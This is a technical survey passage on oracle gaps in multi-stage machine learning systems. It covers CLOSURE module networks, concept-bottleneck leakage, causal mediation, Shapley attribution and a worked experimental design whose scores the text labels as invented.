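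Even the strongest models make some errors after describing an image correctly. In *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026), models described 209 picture puzzles and then solved them. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still missed about 9% to 12% of the puzzles whose descriptions a judging model had accepted. That judge disagreed with people on 6% to 8% of these two models' descriptions, so some of the apparent reasoning errors may come from wrong descriptions that it accepted. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also left out puzzles about rotation and three-dimensional shapes, where perception probably matters most, because text couldn't capture them faithfully.

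*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) comes closest to Shi and colleagues' crossed design. Its models infer a visual concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. One run supplies the correct attributes of each picture and leaves the reasoning to the model. Another gives a solver the attributes that the model read from the pictures, which makes the reasoning perfect. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.849 with correct attributes and 0.793 with the solver, so perception errors lowered its score slightly more than reasoning errors did.

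Most of the 16 models had more trouble with reasoning than with perception. Ten scored 0.46 to 0.69 even with correct attributes, although all but one could apply a rule almost perfectly once told it. The main analysis measured the loss from reasoning errors with perfect perception, but the loss from perception errors with the model's own imperfect reasoning. When both measurements started from the unaided model, the conclusion held for 13 of the 16 models. With that change, perception became the larger problem in the InternVL3.5 family at 2 billion parameters instead of 8 billion.

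## CLOSURE: gold programs for new combinations of familiar operations

Gold programs barely raise accuracy on ordinary CLEVR questions, whose patterns the program generator has seen in training. The CLOSURE benchmark combines familiar phrases in patterns that are absent from the training questions. On these questions, gold programs raise accuracy by about 9 points for one module network and 19 points for another, although both get their predicted programs from the same kind of generator. The first network gains less because its modules often fail even when the program is correct.

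### Seven tests built from familiar phrases

CLEVR questions can identify an object by its position ("left of the red cylinder") or by a property it shares with another object ("the same size as the red block"). In the training questions, "and" can join two positions, but never a position and a shared property. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) identified seven missing combinations of this kind and generated 3,600 test questions for each. It changes only the questions between training and testing, unlike CoGenT, which changes the pictures.

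One question asks for the colour of the object that is left of the red cylinder and the same size as the red block. The program finds everything left of the cylinder and everything the same size as the block, keeps the object in both sets, and returns its colour. Each of these operations appears in the training programs, but not in this combination.

For each test, Bahdanau and colleagues also scored the models on the most similar questions that CLEVR allows, such as ones with two positions joined by "and". These scores help separate the effect of the new combination from difficulties that were already there, such as counting. With gold programs, both module networks score about 90% or more on all of these familiar questions.

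### Tensor and vector modules

The older of the two designs comes from Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues' 2017 system. Each module outputs a tensor, here a grid with a list of feature values for every position in the image. Only the module that starts a program takes the image itself as input.

Bahdanau and colleagues designed the other kind. Every module receives the image features and the outputs of earlier modules. It rescales each feature *x* to γ*x* + β, where γ and β depend on the operation and on the earlier outputs, and then applies filters that all operations share. It keeps only the largest value of each feature across the image, so its output is a single vector (a list of numbers).

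They suspected that the tensors were too large. Modules that always train next to each other could come to depend on details that a different neighbour wouldn't supply, and a vector has less room for such details. Two intermediate designs that fell short on CLOSURE support this explanation. One gave every tensor module access to the image, and the other shared the filters but kept the tensor output. On another task, though, tensor modules generalised perfectly in Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues' three-module network when it had the tree layout.

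Ordinary CLEVR questions can't distinguish the two designs. Tensor modules score 97.9% and vector modules 98.0%, with either predicted or gold programs.

### Accuracy with predicted and gold programs

The program generator learned from all of CLEVR's roughly 700,000 gold programs. The table also includes NS-VQA, Yi and colleagues' system with hand-written functions. In the test names, "mat" stands for a matching property and "spa" for a spatial position. "Embed" means one description is inside another, and "compare" means the question compares two objects. The last row gives the unweighted average of the seven tests. The CLOSURE paper doesn't report this average.

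| Test | Tensor, predicted | Tensor, gold | Vector, predicted | Vector, gold | NS-VQA, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| and_mat_spa | 37.6% | 64.9% | 32.5% | 86.3% | 33.3% |
| or_mat | 34.1% | 44.8% | 64.9% | 91.5% | 69.5% |
| or_mat_spa | 25.5% | 47.9% | 47.4% | 88.6% | 50.4% |
| embed_spa_mat | 95.6% | 98.1% | 97.2% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| embed_mat_spa | 79.8% | 79.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
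| compare_mat | 89.2% | 90.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% | 96.1% |
| compare_mat_spa | 89.8% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| **Average** | **64.5%** | **73.8%** | **75.6%** | **94.4%** | **77.2%** |

The three tests with "and" or "or" account for more than nine tenths of both oracle gaps. On or_mat, the gap is 11 points with tensor modules and 27 with vector modules. The tensor gap is small because the modules score only 44.8% even with gold programs, so that gap alone could make the predicted programs look better than they are. NS-VQA, which rarely fails when it has a correct program, still missed 30% of these questions.

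On embed_mat_spa, the tensor modules score the same with predicted programs as with gold ones. The predicted programs are good here, since NS-VQA scores 97.3% with them, but the tensor modules still get a fifth of the questions wrong. They get only 2% wrong on similar CLEVR questions, so most of these errors come from running familiar modules in an unfamiliar order.

### The part of the gain that needs both

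Arranging the averages by modules and programs gives a two-by-two comparison:

| | Predicted program | Gold program | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor modules | 64.5 | 73.8 | 9.3 |
| Vector modules | 75.6 | 94.4 | 18.8 |
| Gain from vector modules | 11.1 | 20.5 | 9.5 |

The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction, the amount by which better modules increase the value of better programs:

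interaction = (94.4 − 75.6) − (73.8 − 64.5) = 9.5

Changing both the modules and the programs raises accuracy by 29.9 points, from 64.5% to 94.4%. Better programs alone add 9.3 of these points and better modules alone add 11.1. The remaining 9.5 appear only when both change, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. Programs therefore seem to account for 31% of the total gain if a researcher changes them first, but 63% if the modules change first.

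A simple model explains why the gap depends on the modules. Suppose the generator writes a correct program for a share *p* of the questions. Let *m* be the accuracy of the answering stage with a correct program and *w* its accuracy with a wrong one. If *m* is the same for easy and hard questions, then

S_pred = p × m + (1 − p) × w

S_gold = m

oracle gap = (1 − p) × (m − w)

The first factor, 1 − *p*, is the share of wrong programs. The second is how much better the answering stage does with a correct program than with a wrong one. The gap is therefore near zero if nearly all the programs are correct or if correct programs don't help the answering stage.

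The and_mat_spa test comes close to isolating the second factor. Its questions ask for an object's size, material, shape or colour. Size and material each have two possible values, shape has three and colour has eight. If the four properties come up equally often, guessing at random among the possible values of the property in question would be correct about 36% of the time. All three systems score between 32% and 38% with predicted programs, so on average those programs were no more useful than guessing. On this test, vector modules score 21 points higher than tensor modules with gold programs but 5 points lower with predicted ones, so testing only the complete systems would have hidden the vector modules' advantage.

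### Program errors without module errors

NS-VQA gives the clearest measure of the generator's errors, because its functions carry out any valid program correctly. Bahdanau and colleagues describe the generator as NS-VQA's only learned part, and their version scored 100% on CLEVR, so vision errors can't have mattered much. With gold programs it should score close to 100% on CLOSURE, which would make its oracle gap about 23 points. The gap grows as the answering stage improves, from 9 points with tensor modules to 19 with vector modules and about 23 with hand-written functions.

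NS-VQA's share of correct programs is probably lower than its 77.2% accuracy, because a wrong program can still produce the right answer. Yi and colleagues explain that when a program can't run, the original system picks an answer at random from those its last function could return.

On or_mat, the vector modules' score had a standard deviation of 25 points across training runs with predicted programs, but only 0.8 with gold ones. Most of the variation therefore came from the generator, so a single training run could have produced a very different oracle gap.

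This makes the size of the interaction uncertain. Bahdanau and colleagues trained the tensor modules five times and the vector modules ten times. If the runs are independent and a bad generator lowers the score on all seven tests at once, the standard error of the 9.5-point figure is about 5 points. The vector modules' 20.5-point lead with gold programs is much more certain, with a standard error of little more than 1 point under the same assumptions.

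Later work largely solved program generation. *Span-based Semantic Parsing for Compositional Generalization* (2020) found that standard program generators scored between 51% and 64% on CLOSURE, while a parser that builds the program from phrases of the question was nearly perfect after training on only 10,000 examples. *On graph-based reentrancy-free semantic parsing* (2023) reports 99.6% with another kind of parser. These scores count a program as correct if running it gives the right answer. With programs this good, each module network should score nearly as well as it does with gold programs, which is about 94% with vector modules but only 74% with tensor modules.

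### Thirty-six examples of each new pattern

A few training examples can also correct the generator. Bahdanau and colleagues added 36 questions from each test to the training data, 252 in all, and repeated them 300 times to offset the much larger CLEVR set. In some runs these questions came with gold programs, which is a form of intermediate supervision, and in others only with answers.

With the programs, NS-VQA reached 100% on all three of the "and" and "or" tests, where it had scored between 33% and 70%. A very small amount of labelling therefore closed most of its 23-point gap.

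Without the gold programs, NS-VQA and the vector network had to search for programs that gave the right answers, much as Hu and colleagues' network searched for layouts. The search worked on six of the seven tests. It usually failed on the seventh, and_mat_spa, because the generator gave the correct programs such a low probability that the search never tried one.

MAC, which doesn't use programs, had the opposite pattern. It improved greatly on and_mat_spa because it could learn from the answers directly. But on six of the seven tests it remained 5 to 20 points below its score on similar CLEVR questions.

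Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, tried to improve the programs by changing how the generator was trained. They repeatedly replaced it with a new one, trained only briefly on its predecessor's programs. Regular patterns are quicker to learn, so they should survive while irregular ones disappear. With 100 gold programs, the method roughly matched the CLEVR accuracy that Johnson and colleagues' system reached with 18,000. It also did better on CLOSURE than the same kind of network trained without the replacements.

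### When a correct program doesn't help

Some answering stages benefit even less from gold programs than the tensor modules do. In *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022) trained one standard transformer on CLEVR questions and another on the gold programs instead. Both scored about 97% on CLEVR. On CLOSURE, the first scored 57.4% and the second 64.5%. The 7-point difference isn't an oracle gap, because the models differed in training as well as in test input. But the second model's drop from CLEVR to CLOSURE shows that a model can learn to use familiar programs without being able to follow new ones.

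On embed_spa_mat, the transformer given programs scored 59.7% and the one given questions scored 97.0%, even though the programs were correct and complete. In one example from another test, Yamada and colleagues traced which parts of the program and image the model attended to. The model seemed to combine two sets of objects before finding the members of one of them, following an order that had worked on a similar training question.

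They then built a network of small transformer modules, one for each operation, and connected the modules according to the program. With gold programs, the network scored 95.4% on CLOSURE. To find out what explained this accuracy, they compared versions with 12 modules connected in a chain. When each module always handled the same group of operations, accuracy was 93.7%, or 93.0% if the operations were grouped at random. When the choice of module depended instead on the step's position in the program, accuracy fell to 68.4%.

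*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* gave the vector modules separate image-processing networks for different groups of operations, such as colour and shape. This raised accuracy on CoGenT's pictures with new colour combinations from 73.2% to 77.3%. But on CLOSURE's new questions, the modified network averaged only 80.6% with gold programs, 14 points below the original vector modules. The score with gold programs therefore depends on the answering stage as well as the benchmark.

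### A model without programs

Vani and colleagues write that module networks need gold layouts in practice to handle new combinations. In *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*, Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020) got similar results without any programs. Their model, GLT, identifies which objects each phrase of the question refers to, starting with single words and combining neighbouring phrases into longer ones until it has covered the question.

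A phrase can usually split in several places, and nobody tells the model which split is right. It therefore tries them all and takes a weighted average:

h = sum over k of α_k × h_k

Here, *h_k* is the representation of the phrase when it splits at point *k*, and α_k is the weight the model gives to that split. As in Stack-NMN, this averaging lets the model learn the structure from the final answers alone.

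GLT scored 96.1% on CLOSURE, while the vector modules scored 94.4% with gold programs. This 1.7-point lead is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.5 points over GLT's four runs. GLT also scored 1.1 points higher on ordinary CLEVR questions, so better vision may explain much of the difference. Its object detector learned from 5,000 images with gold scene data.

The scoring also differed slightly, because Bogin and colleagues noticed that embed_mat_spa questions are ambiguous. If a question asks about a sphere beside a cyan object "that is the same size as" a cube, the quoted phrase could describe either the sphere or the cyan object. CLOSURE always assumes it describes the cyan object, and the gold program encodes that reading explicitly. For GLT, Bogin and colleagues accepted either reading as long as the model used it consistently.

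Even a tie would show that 94.4% is not a ceiling for systems without gold programs. It is not a ceiling for programs either, because CLOSURE's answers come from running the gold programs on the scene graphs, which gives 100% by construction. The vector modules' errors account for the missing 5.6 points. The same modules average 96.6% on familiar questions, so they lose 3.4 points even without new combinations.

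GLT's design did provide some of the structure that a gold program would have supplied for each question. It has built-in operations for taking the intersection and union of two sets of objects, which Bogin and colleagues added specifically for CLEVR. When they left it with only a general-purpose visual operation, accuracy stayed at 99% on CLEVR but fell to 83.8% on CLOSURE. Replacing the step-by-step phrase representations with those of a standard sequence network also lowered CLOSURE accuracy, to 83.5%.

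## How to read large, small and negative gaps

On CLOSURE, gold programs added 9 points to one module network and 19 to another, although both used the same kind of program generator. An oracle gap therefore depends on more than the first stage. The table lists the main cases, with gaps in points of accuracy or F1. A negative gap means the system did better with its own intermediate output than with the gold one.

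| Case | What gold replaced | Answering stage retrained? | Oracle gap | Readings that remain open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 2018 baseline | Ten paragraphs | Not stated | 8.7 or 10.8 | Less clutter, hints in the choice of sentences, different training |
| HotpotQA, sentence chains | A predicted chain | Yes | 9.4 | Better links between facts, or just the answer being in the text more often |
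| StrategyQA | Retrieved paragraphs | Yes | 7.1 | Missing facts, or help with steps the question hides |
| FRAMES, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Articles from five rounds of search | No | 6.9 | Search errors, partly hidden by weaker instructions in the gold run |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 | Results of a keyword search loop | No | 78.9 | A weak retriever, bad queries, documents that point to the answer |
| Chemistry, GPT-4o | Passages from its own searches | No | −25.6 | Less written reasoning with gold, facts missing from gold |
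| Polish law | Retrieved articles | No | −2.0 | Chance |
| CLEVR, scene graphs | Detected graph | Yes | 2.1 | Detector errors, or recognition inside the modules |
| GQA, symbolic executor | Predicted graph | No | 54.8 | Vision errors, or guessing the annotator's words |
| CLOSURE, tensor modules | Predicted programs | No | 9.3 | Good programs, or modules that can't use good programs |
| CLOSURE, vector modules | Predicted programs | No | 18.8 | Program errors that better modules make visible |

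In several of these comparisons, more than the intermediate output differs. The rows marked "yes" compare separately trained models, and the FRAMES and chemistry rows compare runs with different instructions.

### What the size and the sign can mean

Suppose the answering stage always gives the same answer to the same input. Swapping in gold then has no effect on questions where the system's own intermediate output already matched it, so

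oracle gap = q × d

where q is the share of questions on which the two differ, and d is the average change in score on those questions. Unlike the formula in the CLOSURE section, this one doesn't assume that the answering stage is equally accurate on easy and hard questions.

A gap is large only when both q and d are large. The usual reading is that the first stage makes many mistakes and the answering stage would do well without them. This fits the CoGenT pictures, where a detector mistook purple cubes for cylinders. But d can also be large because the gold text states the answer, as it did for the pig with an extra leg. On BrowseComp-Plus, the gold documents supply some of the reasoning along with the text. On GQA, the gold graph shares the answer key's wording and mistakes.

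A small gap is good news if the first stage's output is nearly as useful as the gold output. In Barati and colleagues' HotpotQA system, q was about a third, but the sentences the first stage selected instead of the gold ones worked almost as well. The gap is also small if the answering stage fails even with gold input, as the tensor modules do on CLOSURE's "or" questions, or if the model hardly needs the intermediate output, as on the Polish law questions.

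When the gap is zero, the first stage may have reproduced the gold outputs exactly. Hu and colleagues' layout predictor nearly did so on CLEVR, but further training produced layouts that seemed to suit the modules better. Gains on some questions can also cancel losses on others, as nearly happened for Mistral Large on the chemistry questions. The gap is also zero if the model ignores the intermediate output, which the empty condition would reveal.

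A negative gap of a few questions may be due to chance, as on the Polish law test. GPT-4o had a much larger negative gap on chemistry, mostly because it wrote less when given the gold paragraphs. The gold version can also be harder to read, which may explain why models did worse on questions about time when given RECON's structured records. Finally, the system's own output may contain information that the gold version lacks, and the clearest evidence of this comes from concept bottleneck models.

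### Fixing a mediator

Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients who get headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug is the cause, aspirin is the mediator and recovery is the outcome.

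Write x for taking the drug and x* for not taking it. Z(x) is the amount of aspirin a patient takes when on the drug, and Y(x, z) is the patient's outcome with treatment x and aspirin z. The controlled direct effect compares drug and no drug while everyone takes the same fixed dose z:

CDE(z) = E[Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z)]

The natural indirect effect withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken on it:

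NIE = E[Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))]

In a multi-stage system, let x mean that the first stage runs and x* that it doesn't. The mediator is the intermediate output, and Y is the score on a question. Supplying the gold intermediate sets the mediator to a chosen value g, whatever the first stage would have produced. The first stage usually doesn't run at all in the gold condition, so the three scores are

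S_none = E[Y(x*, Z(x*))]

S_pred = E[Y(x, Z(x))]

S_gold = E[Y(x*, g)]

The realised gain is the total effect of running the first stage. It equals the natural indirect effect if the first stage can influence the answer only through its output. A selector that passes sentences to a separate reader meets this condition. Once those sentences are fixed, running the selector does not change the answer, so every controlled direct effect is zero.

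If the model writes partial answers during a search loop and can reuse them, the realised gain includes a direct effect of that extra writing. To isolate the natural indirect effect, a researcher could save the passages the loop collected and paste them into the prompt used for the empty condition. None of the three standard runs does this.

The three conditions don't estimate the controlled direct effect either. At the gold value it is E[Y(x, g) − Y(x*, g)], and the gold condition supplies only the second term. The missing term matters because

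oracle gap = E[Y(x, g) − Y(x, Z(x))] − CDE(g)

The gap has two parts. The first is the benefit of correcting the intermediate output while everything else stays the same. The second is what the system loses because the rest of the first stage no longer runs. For GPT-4o on chemistry, the gold run with step-by-step instructions can serve as a rough substitute for the missing run. The gap of −25.64 then splits into −3.88 for the change of evidence and −21.76 for the lost reasoning.

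Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because, as Pearl explains, researchers would have to test the same patients with and without the drug. But a program can answer the same question under every condition. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists the other main requirements for measuring these effects, which amount to assuming that the cause and the mediator are assigned as if at random among otherwise similar cases. A substitution experiment meets these requirements because the researcher sets both the cause and the mediator.

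Sorting questions by what a system happened to retrieve doesn't satisfy these conditions. In the chemistry study, models did much better on questions where the retrieval loop had found something about every hop, but some of that difference probably exists because questions with easily found evidence are also easier to answer.

Direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Suppose a drug cures a patient only when combined with aspirin, neither does anything alone, and the patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The total effect of the drug is a cure, but the natural direct effect (the drug without aspirin) and the natural indirect effect (aspirin without the drug) are both zero. The interaction between programs and modules on CLOSURE is similar.

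The intervention also changes a value inside the system, not the thing that value describes. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting a model's value for swelling can improve its arthritis grading, even though reducing the swelling would not treat the disease.

### Answering stages trained on different inputs

A gold intermediate may be correct and still unlike anything the answering stage saw in training. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training their X-ray models, in which g predicts clinical features from the image x, and f predicts the arthritis grade y:

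- Independent training fits f to the radiologists' features c, by minimising the loss of f(c) against y.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to its predictions, by minimising the loss of f(g(x)) against y.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising the loss of f(g(x)) against y plus λ times the loss of g(x) against c.

A small λ lets the model adjust the features to help predict the grade. Independent training matches the gold condition at test time, while the other two methods match the predicted condition.

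*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reports root mean square errors that can be used to estimate the effect of this mismatch. These errors are roughly the typical size of a mistake, here on a scale of grades from 0 to 3. The independent model's error was 0.44 with predicted features and 0.16 with gold ones, a gap of 0.28. A sequential model, whose answering stage had learned from predictions, had an error of 0.42 with predicted features. When each answering stage gets the kind of input it was trained on, the gap is therefore 0.42 minus 0.16, or 0.26, so mismatch accounts for only about 0.02 of the original 0.28.

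In Koh and colleagues' study of bird classifiers, the effect of a correct label depended on how the system encoded "yes". Two of the three training methods passed raw scores to the answering stage instead of probabilities, and no annotator can supply a correct raw score. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced each score with the 5th or 95th percentile value from the training data. When they passed probabilities in a joint model instead, its error in normal use rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but it benefited more from gold attributes.

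The form of the answering stage also mattered. On the X-rays, gold features helped a single linear layer less than a three-layer network, for reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain. The two models were similarly accurate without gold features.

Language models can react even more strongly to unfamiliar labels. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, a revised version of a paper first posted in December 2025, tested models on questions whose retrieved documents disagree, are out of date or don't contain an answer. They trained models to judge each document, name the type of conflict, and then answer or refuse. At test time, they added the gold conflict type to the prompt. (A panel of language models produced the document labels, and human reviewers agreed with 92% of a sample of its verdicts.)

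One of their measures is the share of claims in an answer that a cited document supports, from 0 to 1. Providing the gold conflict type lowered this share by 0.006 in the trained models and by 0.238 in the untrained ones. A correct label can thus look harmful when the model has not learned to use it. Someone who tested only the untrained models might have concluded that providing the conflict type doesn't help.

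### Predictions that contain more than the label

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* also trained models that graded the X-rays from a single feature. With joint training, the model's prediction of the tenth feature alone gave an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 from all ten. The radiologists' value for that feature gave 0.80. Joint training had evidently put information about the grade in the predicted feature. The 0.44 and 0.80 come from different answering stages, so this isn't a strict substitution, but the radiologists' value gave the higher error for all ten features.

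Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much A reveals about B. If C is the gold feature, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the answer, the representation leaks when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

It can also leak information about other features. Either kind can make a system's own output more useful than gold.

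Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise fours and fives on a set of handwritten digits that contained neither. Every gold label was therefore "no", which is useless for telling odd digits from even ones. But a second network that received only the first one's probabilities could do so with 69% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The probabilities reflected how much each digit resembled a four or a five, which gave the second network some information about the digit's shape.

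In another of their tests, a model had to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive. It was scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. The signs of two numbers determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. When they differ, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A quarter of the time, the "yes" case and the "no" case both have differing signs and can only be ranked by chance, so the best possible AUC from two gold signs is 1 − 0.25/2, or 0.875. A network given the gold signs scored 0.875. A jointly trained model with only two features, each labelled with one sign, scored 0.999, so its features must have carried information about the third number.

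Rounding each prediction to yes or no may not prevent leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that models that round cannot leak, by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no features captured more about the digits than expected. Rounding also preserves the pattern of mistakes. If a network labelled some nines "four" but never an eight, its rounded predictions would still help separate odd digits from even ones, even though the gold label for "four" is always "no".

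*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage with what is in effect a reversed oracle gap. It trains one simple classifier on predicted features and another on gold features, then subtracts the gold-feature F1 score from the predicted-feature F1 score. Training a separate classifier for each input removes the mismatch problem. But prediction errors lower the predicted-feature score while leakage raises it, so the two effects can cancel out. The method makes this less likely by starting with the features least related to the answer, where errors lower the score only slightly.

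A leakage score near zero isn't always a good sign either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more a model's predicted features reveal about the answer than their true values do. Three kinds of model scored between 0.05 and 0.11. A fourth scored 0.0017 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its features.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful, since annotators rarely record every feature a task needs. One bird classifier had 22 labelled attributes and 500 extra values that it could use freely. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model whose answering stage had learned only from the 22 gold attributes. The two models also weighted the attributes similarly, sharing about 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for a given species.

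Some models of this kind barely improve when they receive gold attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga restored the improvement by adding a term to the training loss that scores the model's answer after gold attributes have replaced its own:

L_int = E[loss of f(g(x | C := c)) against y]

Here g(x | C := c) is the model's representation of the image with the gold values c written over it. This effectively trains the model under the gold condition. A near-zero gap may therefore mean only that a model was never trained this way.

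The extra values also affect what S_gold measures. Given several gold attributes, the classifier with 500 extra values scored higher than the other model did with all 22. The additional accuracy must have come from what the classifier had extracted from the picture.

### Gains that don't add up

An intermediate output often has several parts, and researchers sometimes supply gold versions of them one at a time. *WorldFact-Bench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with pairs of images. Each pair contains an original image and one edited to contradict a fact, such as a keyboard whose top row begins Q-W-F-R. A model receives one image at a time and must classify it as real or fake without being told what to check. It gets credit only if it classifies both images correctly.

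Chen and colleagues' agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, searches the web for facts to compare with the image. They gave it the gold entity (the thing to identify), the gold attribute (the property to check), the gold evidence, or all three. The table shows the gains in points over the agent's normal score. In "direct" pairs, the thing to check is explicit. "Grounded" pairs require identifying an object or attribute first, "knowledge" pairs require specialist facts, and "compositional" pairs require combining several observations.

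| Pairs | Normal score | Entity | Attribute | Evidence | Sum of the three | All three together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 25.29% | −2.65 | +0.62 | +11.19 | +9.16 | +43.95 | +34.79 |
| Grounded | 10.41% | +15.42 | +28.13 | +42.26 | +85.81 | +63.77 | −22.04 |
| Knowledge | 15.01% | +3.75 | +11.17 | +45.34 | +60.26 | +65.62 | +5.36 |
| Compositional | 28.53% | +1.94 | +12.19 | +22.73 | +36.86 | +47.94 | +11.08 |
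| **All pairs** | **18.46%** | **+5.20** | **+13.46** | **+31.56** | **+50.22** | **+56.43** | **+6.21** |

Over all pairs, the separate gains add up to 50.22 points, close to the joint gain of 56.43, but only because opposite gaps on direct and grounded pairs partly cancel in the average. On direct pairs, the joint gain from the three items is almost five times the sum of their separate gains. On grounded pairs, it is 22 points less than the sum, probably because the items overlap. For example, evidence about the shape of a pelican's bill is likely to name both the pelican and the bill.

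The gold entity lowers the score on direct pairs by 2.65 points, or about seven of 281 pairs. Chen and colleagues give no confidence interval for this drop, so it may be due to chance. Even with all three gold items, the agent misjudges a quarter of the pairs, and they caution that their results don't identify the cause of every remaining error.

When gains don't add up, the credit each item receives depends on the order in which the researcher supplies them. One solution is to average over every order. With two items, A and B,

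credit for A = ½ × (S_A − S_neither) + ½ × (S_both − S_B)

This average is known in game theory as the Shapley value, and the credits always sum to the joint gain.

Mishra and colleagues report the necessary runs for their trained models. They supplied the gold conflict type, gold notes containing a verdict and a key fact for each document, or both. One score measures whether the model responds as the type of conflict requires, such as by presenting both sides of a dispute. The conflict type raised this score by 0.013, the notes by 0.008, and both together by 0.011.

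| Order | Credit for the conflict type | Credit for the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict type first | 0.013 | −0.002 |
| Notes first | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Average | 0.008 | 0.003 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the two effects are additive, because the joint effect is within 0.010 of their sum on every measure. But for this measure, 0.010 is nearly as large as the joint effect. Their conclusion is more convincing for the share of supported claims, where replacing the conflict type changed the score by −0.006, replacing the notes changed it by 0.047, and replacing both changed it by 0.046. Averaged over the two orders of replacement, the conflict type contributes −0.0035 and the notes 0.0495, and the order makes little difference.

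The averages in the table are only illustrative. Those for the conflict type cover nine combinations of model and prompt, and the others cover twelve. Mishra and colleagues also treat any difference below 0.034 in a single comparison as uninformative.

On CLOSURE, the same calculation credits about 14 of the 30 points to better programs and 16 to better modules. It splits the 9.5 points that needed both equally between them. This split is only a convention, so the interaction should appear next to the averaged credits. The calculation isn't possible for WorldFact-Bench because it needs accuracy for all eight combinations of the three items, including none and all, and Chen and colleagues report only five. The three combinations of two items are missing. Chen and colleagues ran one of these, the entity with the attribute, but they report only how well the agent found and used evidence in that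 run.

### A design that separates supplied from computed gains

Suppose a team has a retriever and an off-the-shelf language model that answers from the retrieved text. The team tests them on 1,000 questions under the empty, predicted and gold conditions. Every run uses the same instruction to reason before answering and the same output length limit, and the team records how much the model writes.

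In a fourth run, the team gives the model wrong but plausible text. They change the key fact in each gold passage so that it points to a different answer of the same type, keeping the length and format. The result is hard to predict from earlier studies. Irrelevant articles made Cengiz's model worse at naming the right law, while wrong intermediate answers did little harm to Wang and colleagues' mathematics models.

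The team also retrains the answering model separately for the empty, predicted and gold conditions, using the same number of examples and training steps. It doesn't retrain on wrong text, because the model would learn to ignore it. The scores below are invented.

| Text supplied | Off-the-shelf model | Retrained for that input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 34% |
| Wrong but plausible | 24% | – |
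| The system's own | 48% | 56% |
| Gold | 70% | 74% |

For the off-the-shelf model, the realised gain is 18 points and the oracle gap is 22. The system therefore recovered 18 of the 40 available points, or 45%, without gold text at test time.

Since every run covers the same questions, the team can count how many answers changed in each direction. If b answers become correct, c become wrong and n is the number of questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the change is

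(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n}

| Comparison | Became correct | Became wrong | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to the system's own | 220 | 40 | +18 | 15.0 to 21.0 |
| The system's own to gold | 260 | 40 | +22 | 18.9 to 25.1 |
| None to wrong | 40 | 100 | −6 | −8.3 to −3.7 |
| Wrong to gold | 480 | 20 | +46 | 42.7 to 49.3 |

Treating the runs as if they used different questions would widen the interval for the oracle gap from ±3.1 to ±4.2 points. For ratios such as the recovered fraction, the team can use a bootstrap. Xia draws a new sample of the same size from the results, with replacement, recalculates the ratio and repeats this 5,000 times. The middle 95% of these values form the interval. When an analysis makes many comparisons, Xia also adjusts the significance tests, since some differences would otherwise look significant by chance.

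The wrong text lowers the score by 6 points, so the gain from gold text can't come just from a longer prompt. The team should also count how often the model gives the answer the wrong text points to. If it does so on 60% of questions, it is probably copying from the gold text too, and a high S_gold is weak evidence of good reasoning.

Retraining reduces the oracle gap from 22 points to 18. It raises the model's score by 8 points when the model is given the system's own text, but it also raises the score by 4 points when the model is given no text, perhaps because the model has learned the style of the questions. The other 4 points may come from learning to cope with imperfect retrieval. If a bootstrap interval for the reduction in the gap runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points, the team has evidence that mismatch enlarged the original gap, but only a rough estimate of how much.

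That interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. Results can differ widely from run to run, as they did on one of the CLOSURE tests, so the team should retrain each version several times.

Unequal computation across conditions could have changed the result more than retraining did. If the model had answered immediately in the gold condition and scored 58% instead of 70%, the oracle gap would have been 10 points and the recovered fraction 18/28, or 64%, making the retriever look much better even though it hadn't changed.

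If the retriever was trained on gold passages, the 18-point realised gain may depend on them. The team can measure this by training another retriever on only questions and final answers. If the off-the-shelf model scores 41% with this retriever, 11 of the 18 points don't require gold passages at any stage, and the other 7 come from using them in training.
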